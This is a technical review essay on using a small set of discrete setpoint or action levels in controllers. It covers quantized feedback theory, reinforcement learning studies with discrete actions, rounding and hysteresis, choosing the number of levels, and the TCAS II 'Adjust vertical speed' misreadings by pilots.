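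The usual remedy is to rescale the levels, spacing them widely when the process is far from its target and closely when it is near, so that the same few messages can cover both ranges. Kostina and colleagues' scheme needs only two messages, plus and minus, for eigenvalues below 2. On most steps the message gives the sign of the deviation, and the size of the correction depends on how far the controller has narrowed the range. At occasional scheduled steps, the message instead indicates whether the deviation is still within the expected bounds. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches ever larger intervals until it locates the deviation again.

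Zamani and Yang (2026), in *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints*, use a few more messages to handle disturbances of unknown size. Their controller switches between two stages. In the stabilising stage, it divides its current range into equal cells, receives a message identifying the cell the process is in, and moves and resizes the range for the next step. If the process escapes the range, a special message starts the searching stage, in which the controller applies no correction and expands the range faster than the deviation can grow. Another special message means the process is already close to its target. For a single quantity that grows fivefold per step, the design needs eight messages, one for each of six cells plus the two special ones. The deviation dies away if the disturbance does, which a fixed set of six commands can't achieve.

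These schemes reduce communication by giving up the fixed meanings an operator depends on. In a cooling plant, for example, a controller's five levels might mean 5, 7.5, 10, 12.5 and 15 °C in the morning but 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 °C in the afternoon. A screen could show the actual temperature each time, but the operator could no longer list the commands in advance or look them up in a procedure. Fu and Xie also object on engineering grounds that controllers that rescale typically respond very poorly to disturbances, because designers lack good methods for tuning them.

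A proof that six levels can stabilise a process applies to six familiar levels only if the disturbances also stay within known bounds.

### Levels spaced by ratio

Fixed levels can be unevenly spaced. *Stabilization of linear systems with limited information* (Elia and Mitter, 2001) proves that if every correction has to bring the process closer to its target, the coarsest possible spacing is logarithmic, meaning each level is a fixed multiple of the one before.

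The process with an eigenvalue of 5 shows why. Ignoring disturbances, a deviation of $x$ grows to $5x$ in one step. A correction leaves the process closer to the target than before only if it removes more than $4x$ and less than $6x$. A correction of 12 therefore works for deviations between 2 and 3. For deviations just above 3, the next correction has to be less than 18, so each level must be less than 1.5 times the one below it. A sequence such as 8, 12, 18, 27 is exactly at this limit.

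In the general formula, $\rho$ is the ratio of a level to the next larger one:

$$\rho = \frac{1-\delta}{1+\delta}, \qquad \frac{1}{\delta} = \prod_i |\lambda_i|$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the unstable eigenvalues, and $\delta$ is the largest relative error that the rounded command can have. With one eigenvalue of 5, $\delta$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is 2/3, which matches the factor of 1.5. A slower process allows wider spacing. With an eigenvalue of 2, $\rho$ is 1/3 and each level can be almost three times the size of the one below it.

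Ratio spacing needs far fewer levels than even spacing when deviations vary widely in size. To handle deviations from 0.1 to 10 with an eigenvalue of 5, a controller needs 12 logarithmic levels in each direction but more than 130 evenly spaced ones. Ratio spacing might also suit people, who already know the series 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50. Adjacent levels in that series differ by at most a factor of 2.5, which is close enough for eigenvalues up to about 2.3. But the levels are sizes of correction, so they suit increments ("up 2") better than absolute setpoints ("go to 8").

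Strictly, the series must be infinite, because ever smaller deviations need ever smaller corrections. Elia and Mitter also constructed versions with finitely many levels. These bring the process close to its target but, as Fu and Xie describe, leave it in a small limit cycle around it.

Levels must be closer together when information is less complete. In one example from *On Control of Linear Systems Using Quantized Feedback* (Fu and Xie, 2003), $\rho$ has to rise from 0.33 to 0.82 when the measurement, rather than the command, is restricted to levels. Uncertainty about the process can only tighten the spacing further. *Data-driven Control of Unknown Linear Systems via Quantized Feedback* (Zhao, Li and You, 2022) calculates the spacing from recorded data when the process is unknown, and one set of levels then has to work for every process that fits the data.

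All of these results concern stability. A plant manager is more likely to ask for the coarsest levels that keep costs within 1% of the optimum. Fu and Xie explain in *Performance Control of Linear Systems Using Quantized Feedback* that this kind of question is much harder to answer. They give conditions under which a chosen spacing is good enough, but no simple formula for the coarsest one.

### Spacecraft with 3 to 101 choices

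Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, trained 480 controllers in simulation to steer a small spacecraft near another one. Thrust along each of three axes was either continuous or limited to 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 21, 31, 41, 51 or 101 evenly spaced values, always including zero. Thrust is a manipulated variable and not a setpoint, so the levels act directly on the equipment, with no local loop to smooth them.

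In the inspection task, the spacecraft flew around the other vehicle to view 99 points on its surface, and succeeded fully only if it saw them all. In the docking task, it had to reach the other vehicle slowly enough to join it. The researchers ran each task with a maximum thrust of 1 newton (N) and again with 0.1 N. They measured fuel use as the total change in speed that the thrusters produced, in metres per second. Each cell below gives the rate of full success and then the fuel use.

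| Choices per axis | Inspection, 0.1 N | Inspection, 1 N | Docking, 0.1 N | Docking, 1 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46%, 5.2 | 47%, 7.2 | 0%, 15.1 | 0%, 9.6 |
| 5 | 23%, 7.2 | 63%, 6.2 | 100%, 77.1 | 0%, 9.6 |
| 11 | 9%, 6.1 | 44%, 5.2 | 93%, 86.5 | 52%, 50.1 |
| 101 | 0%, 5.8 | 18%, 15.2 | 72%, 99.0 | 100%, 293.4 |
| Continuous | 100%, 10.8 | 45%, 13.0 | 84%, 11.6 | 57%, 13.2 |

These figures average the middle half of the test results, so 100% doesn't rule out a few failures.

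Hamilton and colleagues concluded that three choices at 0.1 N were best for inspection. That version used less than half the fuel of continuous control and earned a higher reward, 8.98 against 8.73. But it saw all 99 points in fewer than half of the tests, whereas continuous control almost always did. Its reward was still higher because the formula gave equal weight to one missed point and one metre per second of fuel, and the three-choice controllers missed about two points while saving more than five metres per second. Someone who needed a complete inspection would choose continuous control from the same data. Five choices at 1 N also earned a slightly higher reward than either, 9.06.

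Continuous control had a clearer advantage in docking, where the final approach needs small adjustments. At 0.1 N it used 11.6 metres per second of delta-v, compared with 77.1 for five choices. But five choices succeeded more often and finished sooner, in about 890 seconds instead of 1,500. With three choices, the spacecraft typically ran out of time without docking.

Chattering was visible in the example flights. With three thrust choices and a maximum of 1 N, the spacecraft jerked back and forth as it corrected its path. A lower maximum thrust or 101 choices made the path smoother, but the thrust still switched frequently between values during docking. The study plots the chattering but doesn't count the switches, so we can't tell from it how much extra wear each version would cause.

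The spacing of the choices mattered as much as their number. Hamilton and colleagues also tried nine choices spaced by factors of ten: zero, and thrusts of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 N in either direction. Docking success was 100%, compared with 32% for nine evenly spaced choices over the same range. This spacing is close to Elia and Mitter's logarithmic pattern, with large corrections far from the target and fine ones near it. The controller still chattered and used 43 metres per second, over three times as much as continuous control.

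The results don't isolate the effect of coarse levels on performance, because the number of choices also changed how hard the controllers were to train. The 101 evenly spaced thrusts include all five coarser ones, so the best possible controller with 101 choices can't be worse than the best with five. Yet in the inspection task at 1 N, the trained controller with 101 choices scored 7.09, against 9.06 with five. The extra choices must have made good behaviour harder to find within the five million training steps. A controller acting at random selects "no thrust" once in 27 tries with three choices per axis, but only about once in a million with 101. Coarse levels can therefore improve a learned controller for reasons unrelated to how well they suit the task, and longer or better training might reverse the ranking.

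The researchers mention that spacecraft operators tend to prefer thrusters that are either fully on or fully off. They expect operators to accept discrete controllers more readily, but no operators took part in the study.

### Keeping only the commands worth having

Even spacing and ratio spacing both treat one quantity at a time, so three setpoints with five levels each produce 125 combinations. Zhou and Mannor (2025), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, instead look for a small set of complete actions that contains a nearly optimal one for each of many situations. Their example is a pharmacy that can't stock every drug. It does well with a painkiller, an antibiotic and whatever else its patients commonly need, and can leave out near-duplicates and treatments for rare conditions.

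They define the loss in any one situation as the value of the best action overall minus the value of the best action in the set. Covering the whole action space with a grid can keep this loss small, because every possible action then has a close neighbour in the set. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of setpoints. Covering three setpoints at intervals of a tenth of their range takes about a thousand points.

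Zhou and Mannor cover only the parts of the action space where the best action is likely to be. Their algorithm samples situations at random, finds a good action for each, and keeps those actions. They prove that the resulting set performs nearly as well as the full action space if similar actions have similar effects. For a cooling plant, an engineer could simulate a few hundred combinations of weather and load, find the best command for each, and perhaps end up with eight or ten commands for the whole plant.

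A smaller set also speeds up learning. In Zhou and Mannor's bound for a simple version of the problem, the loss incurred while learning over $N$ decisions grows roughly with the square root of $N$ and is lower for a smaller set, while the loss from missing actions grows in proportion to $N$. A restricted controller could therefore outperform an unrestricted one over a short trial because it learns faster, but over several years even a small loss per decision would outweigh that advantage.

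The method keeps whichever commands did best in the sample, even if they aren't round numbers. One of them could be 8.37 °C with the pump at 61% of full speed. If an engineer then rounds it to 8 °C and 60% for the operator's benefit, the rounding loss adds to the loss from leaving commands out.

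## How are levels chosen and built into a controller?

An engineer who wants a controller to use levels has to pick the values and decide whether to restrict the controller to those values from the start or round its choices later. Some engineers have used levels to help people understand or follow the controller. Others have used them to make the computation easier or to suit the equipment, without considering operators.

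### Training on a list

The most direct method is to train the controller to choose from a list of allowed commands. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a neural network takes in the state of the plant and outputs a score for each command, which estimates the total future reward from choosing it. The controller picks the command with the highest score. For five chilled-water temperatures, the network might score 7.5 °C at 71, 10 °C at 69 and the other three much lower. An operator could also use these scores to see that 10 °C was a close second.

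The list of possible commands gets long when each command sets several things. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) trained controllers to recommend six settings for intensive-care ventilators, such as the breathing rate and the oxygen concentration. Earlier researchers had mostly divided such settings into bins, or ranges of values, to simplify the computation. With bins that clinicians defined, there were 26,880 possible combinations. Only 1,870 of them, about 7%, appeared in the patient records, and Yousuf and colleagues removed the rest.

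Removing the combinations that clinicians never used made training easier and probably safer. Clinicians have good reason to avoid some combinations, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen, and a controller that learns from records can badly overestimate how well an untried combination would work. But the filter keeps any unsafe combination that clinicians did use, as Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge.

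Their network scored each bin of each setting and added up the six scores, rather than scoring each of the 1,870 combinations separately. For three setpoints with five levels each, this means learning 15 scores instead of 125. The shortcut assumes that the settings don't interact, so it can go wrong when, for example, warm water is acceptable only with a high flow.

### Optimising first and rounding afterwards

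Amazon's warehouses have machines that scan and label packages. If the machines work too fast, the conveyors after them clog, so each machine has several throttling levels that add pauses between packages. With $M$ levels and $N$ machines there are $M^N$ possible commands, or almost ten million for ten machines with five levels each.

Li, Benosman and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control*, trained their controller without discrete levels. They described each machine by one continuous number, its average throttling over 15 minutes, so ten machines need only ten numbers. When the trained controller recommends a value, the software looks up the nearest of the levels the machine already had. The researchers chose this design to reduce computation and to cope with delays between a command and its effect.

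The training data use average levels, so a machine that spent half the interval at level 2 and half at level 6 is recorded as a 4, although a steady 4 may affect the conveyors differently. Li and colleagues tested their controllers only on historical records and a model learned from them. The best algorithm improved the estimated long-term reward by 23% and cut throttling by 3.2% on average, but one of its five training runs cut throttling by 9% and the other four by less than 2%. Li and colleagues did not compare rounded with unrounded commands, so how much rounding worsens performance is unknown.

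Converting a bin back to an exact number can do more damage than sorting numbers into bins. Someone has to turn "oxygen between 40 and 50%" into an exact setting before the ventilator can use it. Yousuf and colleagues took a controller that recommended exact numbers, sorted its recommendations into bins, and converted the bins back in four ways. They scored how closely the results resembled what clinicians had done for similar patients. Higher scores (closer to zero in this table) show a closer resemblance.

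| How the bin became a number | Score |
|---|---|
| No binning, original recommendation | −0.38 |
| Most common value in the bin | −36 |
| Random value, usually near the most common one | −262 |
| Average value in the bin | −619 |
| Random value from anywhere in the bin | −2,453 |

The most common value did far better than the average, presumably because clinicians favour certain settings and an average can fall on a number that hardly any clinician uses. For chilled water, this suggests setting the level at a value operators already use, such as 8 °C, and commanding that exact value instead of "7 to 9". Yousuf and colleagues also warn that showing clinicians only a bin can bias them towards a poor choice within it.

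But a controller that resembles past practice does not necessarily help patients. A controller trained on bins had an estimated reward of −5.42, better than −6.90 for the exact-number controller in the table and −8.83 for the clinicians. However, such estimates become unreliable as a controller's choices depart from those in the records, and the bin-trained controller's choices departed a long way.

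### Small moves, and choosing twice

Increments shorten the list without making the setpoints coarser. In *MuFlex*, the controller had only eleven possible moves at each decision, although the supply-air temperature could take 51 values. Any output between −0.1 and 0.1 rounded to no change, which gave the controller an easy way to leave a setpoint alone. The designers wanted to reflect delays and dead bands in real equipment. (A dead band is a range of small changes to which a device doesn't respond.)

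Engineers can use an existing version of this in Sinergym, a software package for training building controllers. It has a default step of 0.5 °C and a maximum change of 2 °C per decision. Engineers also have to supply the initial setpoints, and later setpoints can be familiar levels only if the initial ones are.

A controller can also choose a level in two steps, first picking a broad interval and then a point within it. In *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge*, Göttl, Pirnay and colleagues (2023) used this method in software that designs chemical plants to separate mixtures that simple distillation can't fully separate. Some of the software's choices were continuous, such as the share of the incoming flow that leaves the top of a distillation column. For these, it picked one of seven intervals and then one of seven points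 in that interval, which gave 49 possible values.

In general, for a range from $a$ to $b$ with $p$ intervals and $q$ points in each, choosing interval $i$ and point $j$ gives

$$a + (i-1)\frac{b-a}{p} + (j-1)\frac{b-a}{pq}$$

For chilled water from 5 to 15 °C, five equal intervals with four points each would give half-degree steps. The second interval, for example, would contain 7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5 °C. Each interval includes its lower end but not its upper one, so the highest level is 14.5 °C. If 15 °C is often the best choice, the engineer has to add it.

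Göttl and colleagues chose this structure so that the software would learn sooner which part of a range was worth exploring. They were designing plants that had not yet been built, so no operators were involved. The structure might also help operators, since a screen could show a range such as "7 to 9" in large type and the exact setpoint in small type beneath it. This is a guess, though, and a continuous controller could use the same screen.

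### Simple commands above a continuous controller

Levels are easier to build in when another controller handles the details, as the local loop does in the chilled-water plant.

In *Learning High-Level Decision Making...*, Contreras, Poh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car with a similar division of work. The standard list for such a car has five commands: keep lane, turn left, turn right, faster and slower. Low-level controllers convert each command into steering and speed. The researchers split every command except "keep lane" into a half and a full version, making nine commands in total.

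On a simulated highway, the controller with nine commands earned more reward during training than the one with five, whose reward occasionally dropped sharply and ended lower. Contreras and colleagues attribute this to smaller changes, which leave the low-level controllers with less to do and make collisions less likely. But Hamilton and colleagues found that extra thrust choices sometimes made spacecraft controllers worse, so a longer list can either help or hurt training. Contreras and colleagues compared five and nine commands only on the highway, which has enough lanes for half a lane change to be useful.

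The aim was to reduce the work of the low-level controllers, and no person monitored the car. When Contreras and colleagues say that a discrete set of targets is "easier to monitor" than a continuous one, in context they mean easier for those controllers.

*AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives household robots seven commands. A user draws a line on a photograph of a room, and the software cuts the line into segments and chooses a command for each: go forward, turn 45 or 90 degrees to either side, check under something, or cover an area. A separate program translates each command into continuous movements for the particular robot, so the same list works for different robots. The researchers tried it on a fixed arm and on a mobile robot with two arms.

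Their user study had 32 participants. Among those aged 65 or over, 92% specified a cleaning task within three attempts by sketching, compared with 48% using menus on a tablet. This is good evidence for sketching but provides little evidence about the seven commands, because participants drew lines and didn't have to use the robot's current command to predict or correct its behaviour.

A short list of commands can also hide a lot about what the robot will do. One of those commands, "cover area", starts a back-and-forth sweep of the floor, so someone who knows it is in force knows the robot's task but not where it will be in a minute. The command "turn 90 degrees" describes the movement fully but leaves its purpose unclear.

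### Taking the levels from plant records

Old records can suggest which levels to use. A plant's logs often contain a few distinct ways of running it, because engineers have tried several versions of a controller over the years. Steckelmacher and Nowé, in *Trustworthy and Explainable Offline Reinforcement Learning...*, describe a way to recover those versions and choose among them. It has three parts:

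1. A neural network learns to reproduce each logged action, but has to pass it through a single whole number, say from 1 to 10. It has little room for anything else, so the number comes to identify which old version of the controller produced the action.
2. Another network divides the possible states of the plant into a few regions.
3. The software calculates which old version did best in each region. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the candidates and keeps the best, then adjusts the regions to improve the result.

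The finished controller looks up the current region and imitates the old version that did best there. Steckelmacher and Nowé wanted people to be able to trust and explain the controller. They argue that in a dangerous plant, a learned controller should only take actions that at least one of its predecessors would have taken.

They tried this on a simulated gas turbine, using records that covered six tunings of one controller. The method chose a strong response to accumulated errors at start-up and a weak one afterwards. Its regions roughly matched start-up, spinning up and steady running, phases an engineer would recognise. But the tuning could not be changed during a simulated run, so they could not test the result in operation, and no operators judged it. The levels here are also tunings, not setpoints, so an operator who knows that tuning 5 is active still doesn't know how far the turbine's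 nozzle is open.

A simpler way to choose setpoint levels would be to count the chilled-water temperatures that operators have entered over several years and keep the most common ones. Operators would know these values, and the equipment would have run at all of them. However, the most common values come mostly from ordinary days.

Levels sampled from a trained controller's actions can leave out values that the task needs. The bachelor's thesis *Discretizing Continuous Action Spaces for Optimal Decision Trees* (Van der Kuil, 2025) took levels from a well-trained controller that balanced a pole on a moving cart. After a few initial moves the controller needed almost no force, so most of the sampled levels were close to zero, and most controllers restricted to such levels failed the task. In another task, swinging up a pendulum, one sample contained only forces in the same direction, and no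 controller that used it reached the goal. A list of chilled-water temperatures taken from mild weather might similarly lack the 5 °C that a heatwave requires. An engineer should therefore add the extremes by hand.

### Rules short enough to read

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For example, the first question might be whether it is above 25 °C outside and, if it is, the next might be whether the building is occupied. If both answers are yes, the controller commands 7.5 °C. Researchers who build a controller this way usually want people to understand it.

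*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) describes a method for controlling heating and cooling. A more complicated controller finds a nearly optimal setpoint for many combinations of room temperature and outside conditions, and software fits a decision tree to these examples. Each branching point tests a single measurement and each end point is a setpoint, so an expert can read and verify the tree. The tree also limits the number of levels, since one with eight end points can issue at most eight setpoints, however finely the range is divided.

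Van der Kuil looked for the best possible tree directly, by trying every tree up to a certain size and skipping those that would behave just like one already tried. The number of possible trees grows in proportion to

$$P^{\,n} A^{\,n+1}$$

where $P$ is the number of questions available, $A$ the number of actions and $n$ the number of questions in the tree. For trees with three questions, going from five actions to eleven multiplies the number of trees by about 23. The thesis set out to make controllers that people can interpret and verify, but this growth is a computational reason for keeping the list short.

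The thesis also compared spacing the actions evenly, bunching them near zero and bunching them near the extremes. The three spacings scored nearly the same on three standard test problems. None scored best on every problem, and even spacing never scored worst. In Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft docking task, however, spacing the thrusts by factors of ten helped a great deal. Even spacing is therefore a reasonable default unless the task needs both very large and very small corrections.

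A controller with few actions can still need a deep decision tree to explain it. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) presents trees for a controller that can only charge a building's battery, discharge it or leave it idle. Some of these trees are deep, which the paper attributes to the controller's complex decision-making. An operator would understand "charge" at once but might have to follow a long chain of questions to find out why the controller chose it.

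### Checking a command after rounding it

An optimiser normally makes sure that its command respects the plant's limits, but rounding the command afterwards can break them. Suppose the water must not be warmer than 8.8 °C today and the optimiser chooses 8.6 °C. Rounding to the nearest whole degree gives 9 °C, which is above the limit.

With one setpoint, the solution is to round towards the safe side, which here means down to 8. This costs more on average than rounding to the nearest level, so it makes sense only near a limit. Which side is safe can also depend on the state of the equipment. Colder water is safer for a room full of servers, but a chiller already at full capacity can't deliver it.

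When there are several setpoints, rounding each one separately can break a limit that depends on them together. Suppose the water temperature can be at most 8 °C when the pump runs at 50% speed, and this limit rises by 0.05 °C for each percentage point of speed above that. The optimiser chooses 8.6 °C and 63%, which is allowed because the limit at 63% is 8.65 °C. With steps of 1 °C and 10%, the nearest levels are 9 °C and 60%. The limit at 60% is 8.5 °C, so the rounded temperature is 0.5 °C too high.

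The software can avoid this by checking all the neighbouring combinations:

| Command | Limit at that pump speed | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 °C, 60% | 8.5 °C | Yes |
| 8 °C, 70% | 9 °C | Yes |
| 9 °C, 60% | 8.5 °C | No |
| 9 °C, 70% | 9 °C | Yes |

The controller can then calculate the costs of the three allowed commands and choose the one with the lowest. If none is allowed, it needs a fallback that engineers have approved in advance. Two setpoints have four combinations of neighbouring levels, but twelve have 4,096. A large plant therefore needs a quicker search, or an optimiser that works with levels from the beginning.

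### Holding a level

Hysteresis adds a margin around each boundary between levels so that the command doesn't switch rapidly back and forth there. With 1 °C steps, the boundary between 8 and 9 °C is at 8.5 °C. If the margin is 0.2 °C, the controller switches from 8 to 9 °C only when the preferred temperature rises above 8.7 °C, and switches back only when it falls below 8.3 °C.

| Preferred temperature (°C) | 8.45 | 8.55 | 8.48 | 8.60 | 8.72 | 8.55 | 8.46 | 8.28 |
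|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest level | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| With a 0.2 °C margin | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The margin reduces the number of changes here from four to two, but it also allows the command to be up to 0.7 °C from the preferred value instead of 0.5 °C. This raises the worst-case rounding cost from $0.25k$ to $0.49k$, where $k$ is the cost of being one degree off.

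It also makes the command depend on what happened earlier. The preferred temperature is 8.55 °C twice in the table, but the controller commands 8 °C the first time and 9 °C the second. An operator comparing two afternoons with the same weather could reasonably think something is wrong. A display could help by showing the thresholds for the next change.

A minimum holding time slows the controller down even when the preferred value is moving fast, which hysteresis doesn't do. Cho, Li and colleagues (2023) used one in *Temporal Transfer Learning for Traffic Optimization with Coarse-Grained Advisory Autonomy*, which studied software that advises human drivers so that traffic flows better. Each piece of advice stays in force for a fixed time, from 0.1 to 40 seconds, because people can't follow instructions that change many times a second.

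It is less clear how long drivers need to respond. *PeRP* (2023), which describes a similar system, allows two to three seconds for a person to perceive an instruction and act on it. Cho and colleagues cite a study in which people needed at least five to eight seconds to take over control of a car. *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (2024) also holds each piece of advice because drivers take time to move to the next.

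Long holding times may do little harm. Cho and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of a single-lane ring road in which advice could stay unchanged for 24 seconds without making traffic worse. They note that longer holding times may reduce performance in more complex places such as highway ramps. The results also depend on drivers following the advice. *PeRP* points out that real drivers deviate from advised speeds, and Cho and colleagues cite later work in which delays and deviations made the advice much less effective.

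Controllers trained for similar holding times sometimes performed very differently, so an engineer can't assume that 20 seconds will work just because 15 and 25 do. Cho and colleagues therefore trained controllers at a few holding times, tested each one at all the other holding times, and kept whichever did best at each.

They also compared advising drivers of a target speed with advising an acceleration. They report that many drivers find a target speed more intuitive, and it is safer to hold. After 24 seconds, a car told to keep to 80 km/h is still doing 80, whereas one accelerating gently at 0.5 metres per second squared is going 43 km/h faster. Similarly, an operator can leave a chiller's setpoint at 8 °C for hours, but cannot leave it rising by a degree an hour.

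All this evidence concerns coarseness in time. The advised speeds and accelerations could take any value in a range, so the research doesn't show that drivers would do better with speeds advised in steps of 10 km/h.

Both safeguards should let the controller move towards the safe side at once. If a limit falls to 7.5 °C while the command is 8 °C, the controller should lower the command without waiting for the preferred value to cross a margin or for an hour to pass.

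### How many levels?

An engineer could try to calculate the best number of levels by putting a price on the operator's effort. Take $L$ evenly spaced levels from 5 to 15 °C. The step size is $10/(L-1)$, and by the rounding-loss formula the average extra cost is $8.33k/(L-1)^2$. Measure everything in units of $k$, so that $k$ becomes 1. For the effort, borrow the logarithm from the Hick-Hyman law and let each doubling of the number of levels cost an amount $c$. The total to minimise is

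$$\frac{8.33}{(L-1)^2} + c\log_2 L$$

The price $c$ is invented. If being one degree off adds 1% to the energy bill, $c = 0.5$ means that the engineer would pay 0.5% of the bill to halve the number of levels. With $c = 0.05$, the engineer would pay only 0.05%.

| Levels | Step size | Rounding cost | Total if $c = 0.5$ | Total if $c = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 °C | 0.521 | 1.68 | 0.637 |
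| 6 | 2 °C | 0.333 | **1.63** | 0.463 |
| 7 | 1.67 °C | 0.231 | 1.64 | 0.372 |
| 8 | 1.43 °C | 0.170 | 1.67 | 0.320 |
| 11 | 1 °C | 0.083 | 1.81 | 0.256 |
| 17 | 0.625 °C | 0.033 | 2.08 | **0.237** |
| 21 | 0.5 °C | 0.021 | 2.22 | 0.240 |

With $c = 0.5$ the best number of levels is six, and anything from five to eight raises the penalty by at most 4%. Reducing $c$, the weight on effort, tenfold to 0.05 roughly triples the best number, to 17.

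Nobody has measured $c$, and the logarithm is doubtful too, since people name a numeral about as fast from a long list as from a short one. The best number of levels also depends on the shape of the penalty curve. If the best temperature is at a moving limit and each degree below it adds a penalty of 1, the rounding term becomes $5/(L-1)$. The best number is then nine for the higher value of $c$ and about 70 for the lower.

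The formula also doesn't account for some lists being easier to use than others of the same length. Seventeen levels would mean setpoints such as 5.625 and 6.25 °C. Using 21 levels raises the cost by only 1.5% and gives half degrees, which most operators would surely prefer. Six levels give 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 °C, a tidy list that leaves out 8 and 10. Eleven levels give whole degrees, at a cost only about 12% above the minimum for the higher value of $c$ and 8% above it for the lower. An engineer who doesn't know $c$ therefore has a good reason to start with whole degrees, or with whole degrees Fahrenheit if the operators use those.

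## What happened when pilots were given fewer collision-avoidance instructions?

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb, descend or change vertical speed when a collision looks possible. The pilot has to understand and obey within seconds. The system's most common instruction used to have four possible target speeds, and an upgrade that Europe began to require in 2012 cut them to one. This is a rare case of engineers removing levels because people misunderstood a command, although they changed other things at the same time.

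### How TCAS II picks an instruction

TCAS II gives a traffic advisory to point out a nearby aircraft. If the threat grows, the system issues a resolution advisory (RA), which tells the pilot how to manoeuvre. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that every RA is vertical because airliners manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally, and because a climb or descent keeps them on their route.

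To choose an RA, the software assumes both aircraft will keep flying as they are and works out when they will be closest. It then simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, each after a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. Finally, it chooses the weakest instruction in that direction that leaves enough distance. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft must pass at least 400 feet apart and the better direction is down. The software tries four instructions: climb at no more than 500 feet per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500, and descend at 2,500. Limiting or stopping the climb would not leave 400 feet, so the software tells the pilot to descend at 1,500.

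If both aircraft have TCAS, the one with the lower transponder address chooses its manoeuvre first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so that they don't both climb or both descend. Each pilot hears the resolution advisory (RA) and sees it on the vertical speed indicator, which marks the speeds to avoid in red and the speeds to fly in green. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots respond.

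### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

Version 7.0 of TCAS II came into use in Europe in 2000. Up to two-thirds of its resolution advisories (RAs) were "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", according to *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012), a bulletin from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation. TCAS typically issued this RA when an airliner was climbing fast towards an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft. Both crews were following the controller's instructions, but TCAS has no information about assigned altitudes, so it projected the climb past that level and predicted a conflict.

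The RA required the pilot to reduce the rate of climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute. The spoken instruction was the same for all four rates and didn't include the rate or the direction, so the pilot had to read both from the display. The correct response was always to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. EUROCONTROL's monitoring found as many as 23 such cases a year.

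*CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report* (Arino, Vallauri and colleagues, 2007) describes an incident from March 2003. An Airbus A320 was climbing towards 26,000 feet at 3,000 feet per minute while another aircraft flew level at 27,000 feet in the opposite direction. As the A320 passed 25,000 feet, its pilot received an RA to limit the climb to 1,000 feet per minute. The pilot instead increased the climb rate to more than 7,000 feet per minute and went through the other aircraft's altitude. According to AeroSafety World (2008), the RA then changed to "Descend" and the crew obeyed, but the descent took time to have any effect. The aircraft passed 300 feet apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles apart horizontally.

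The ambiguous instruction "Adjust vertical speed" was an attempt to fix an earlier problem. Version 6.04a had used "Reduce climb, reduce climb", and some pilots apparently missed the word "reduce" and thought they had to climb. Pilots couldn't mishear the new wording as an instruction to climb, but it didn't specify a direction.

### The green band on the wrong side of zero

Arino and colleagues mostly blame the display. The green band on the vertical speed scale lies above zero for "Climb", when the pilot pulls the nose up, and below zero for "Descend", when the pilot pushes it down. Some pilots therefore reacted to which side of zero was green.

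That habit fails for an aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute with a limit of 1,000. The green band is above zero because a slow climb is still acceptable, but the pilot needs to push. A pilot who follows the habit pulls instead and climbs faster. With a limit of 0, the green band is below zero and the habit works.

Records from one major European airline's A320s fit this explanation. The limit of 0 accounted for 32% of "Adjust vertical speed" RAs, and pilots responded in the wrong direction to fewer than 1% of them. The limits of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 each accounted for 19 to 24%, and pilots responded in the wrong direction to 4 to 7% of them. The spoken instruction was the same for every limit, so the wording alone can't explain the difference. But some pilots given the limit of 0 may have had an easier task, because TCAS also used it to relax an earlier "Climb" or "Descend", when they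 may already have been manoeuvring.

Investigators found wrong responses only in aircraft that showed resolution advisories (RAs) on a vertical speed scale. Some cockpits instead mark the nose angles to avoid, which makes it clearer whether to pull the nose up or push it down.

Air France and Lufthansa improved their training and warned their crews, but pilots continued to respond wrongly to RAs. Some of them believed they were following the RA correctly.

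### The case for "Level off"

To estimate the danger, Arino and colleagues counted 15 wrong responses in French airspace during 2004 and 2005 that took an aircraft past its assigned altitude. That is about 3.8 per million flight hours. On average, the aircraft passed 550 feet apart vertically and 1.06 nautical miles, or about 6,440 feet, apart horizontally. A near mid-air collision means passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and the researchers assumed that one in ten of those is a real collision. The chance that a wrong response ends in a collision is then

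$$\frac{100}{550}\times\frac{500}{6440}\times\frac{1}{10}\approx 0.0014$$

Multiplying by the frequency of wrong responses gives 5.4 collisions per billion flight hours, or about one every 15 years in Europe. This is five times the tolerable rate for a catastrophe caused by equipment. The estimate is rough because it is based on 15 events, with the chance of a very close pass inferred from average distances.

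Version 7.0's second fault was that it sometimes failed to reverse an RA when the other aircraft didn't cooperate. One EUROCONTROL estimate of the combined risk from the two faults was about 10 times the tolerable rate. Another, which Flight International reported, was more than 25 times that rate, equivalent to a collision every three years. According to that analysis, the interval would lengthen to 12 years once every aircraft had version 7.1, which addressed both faults.

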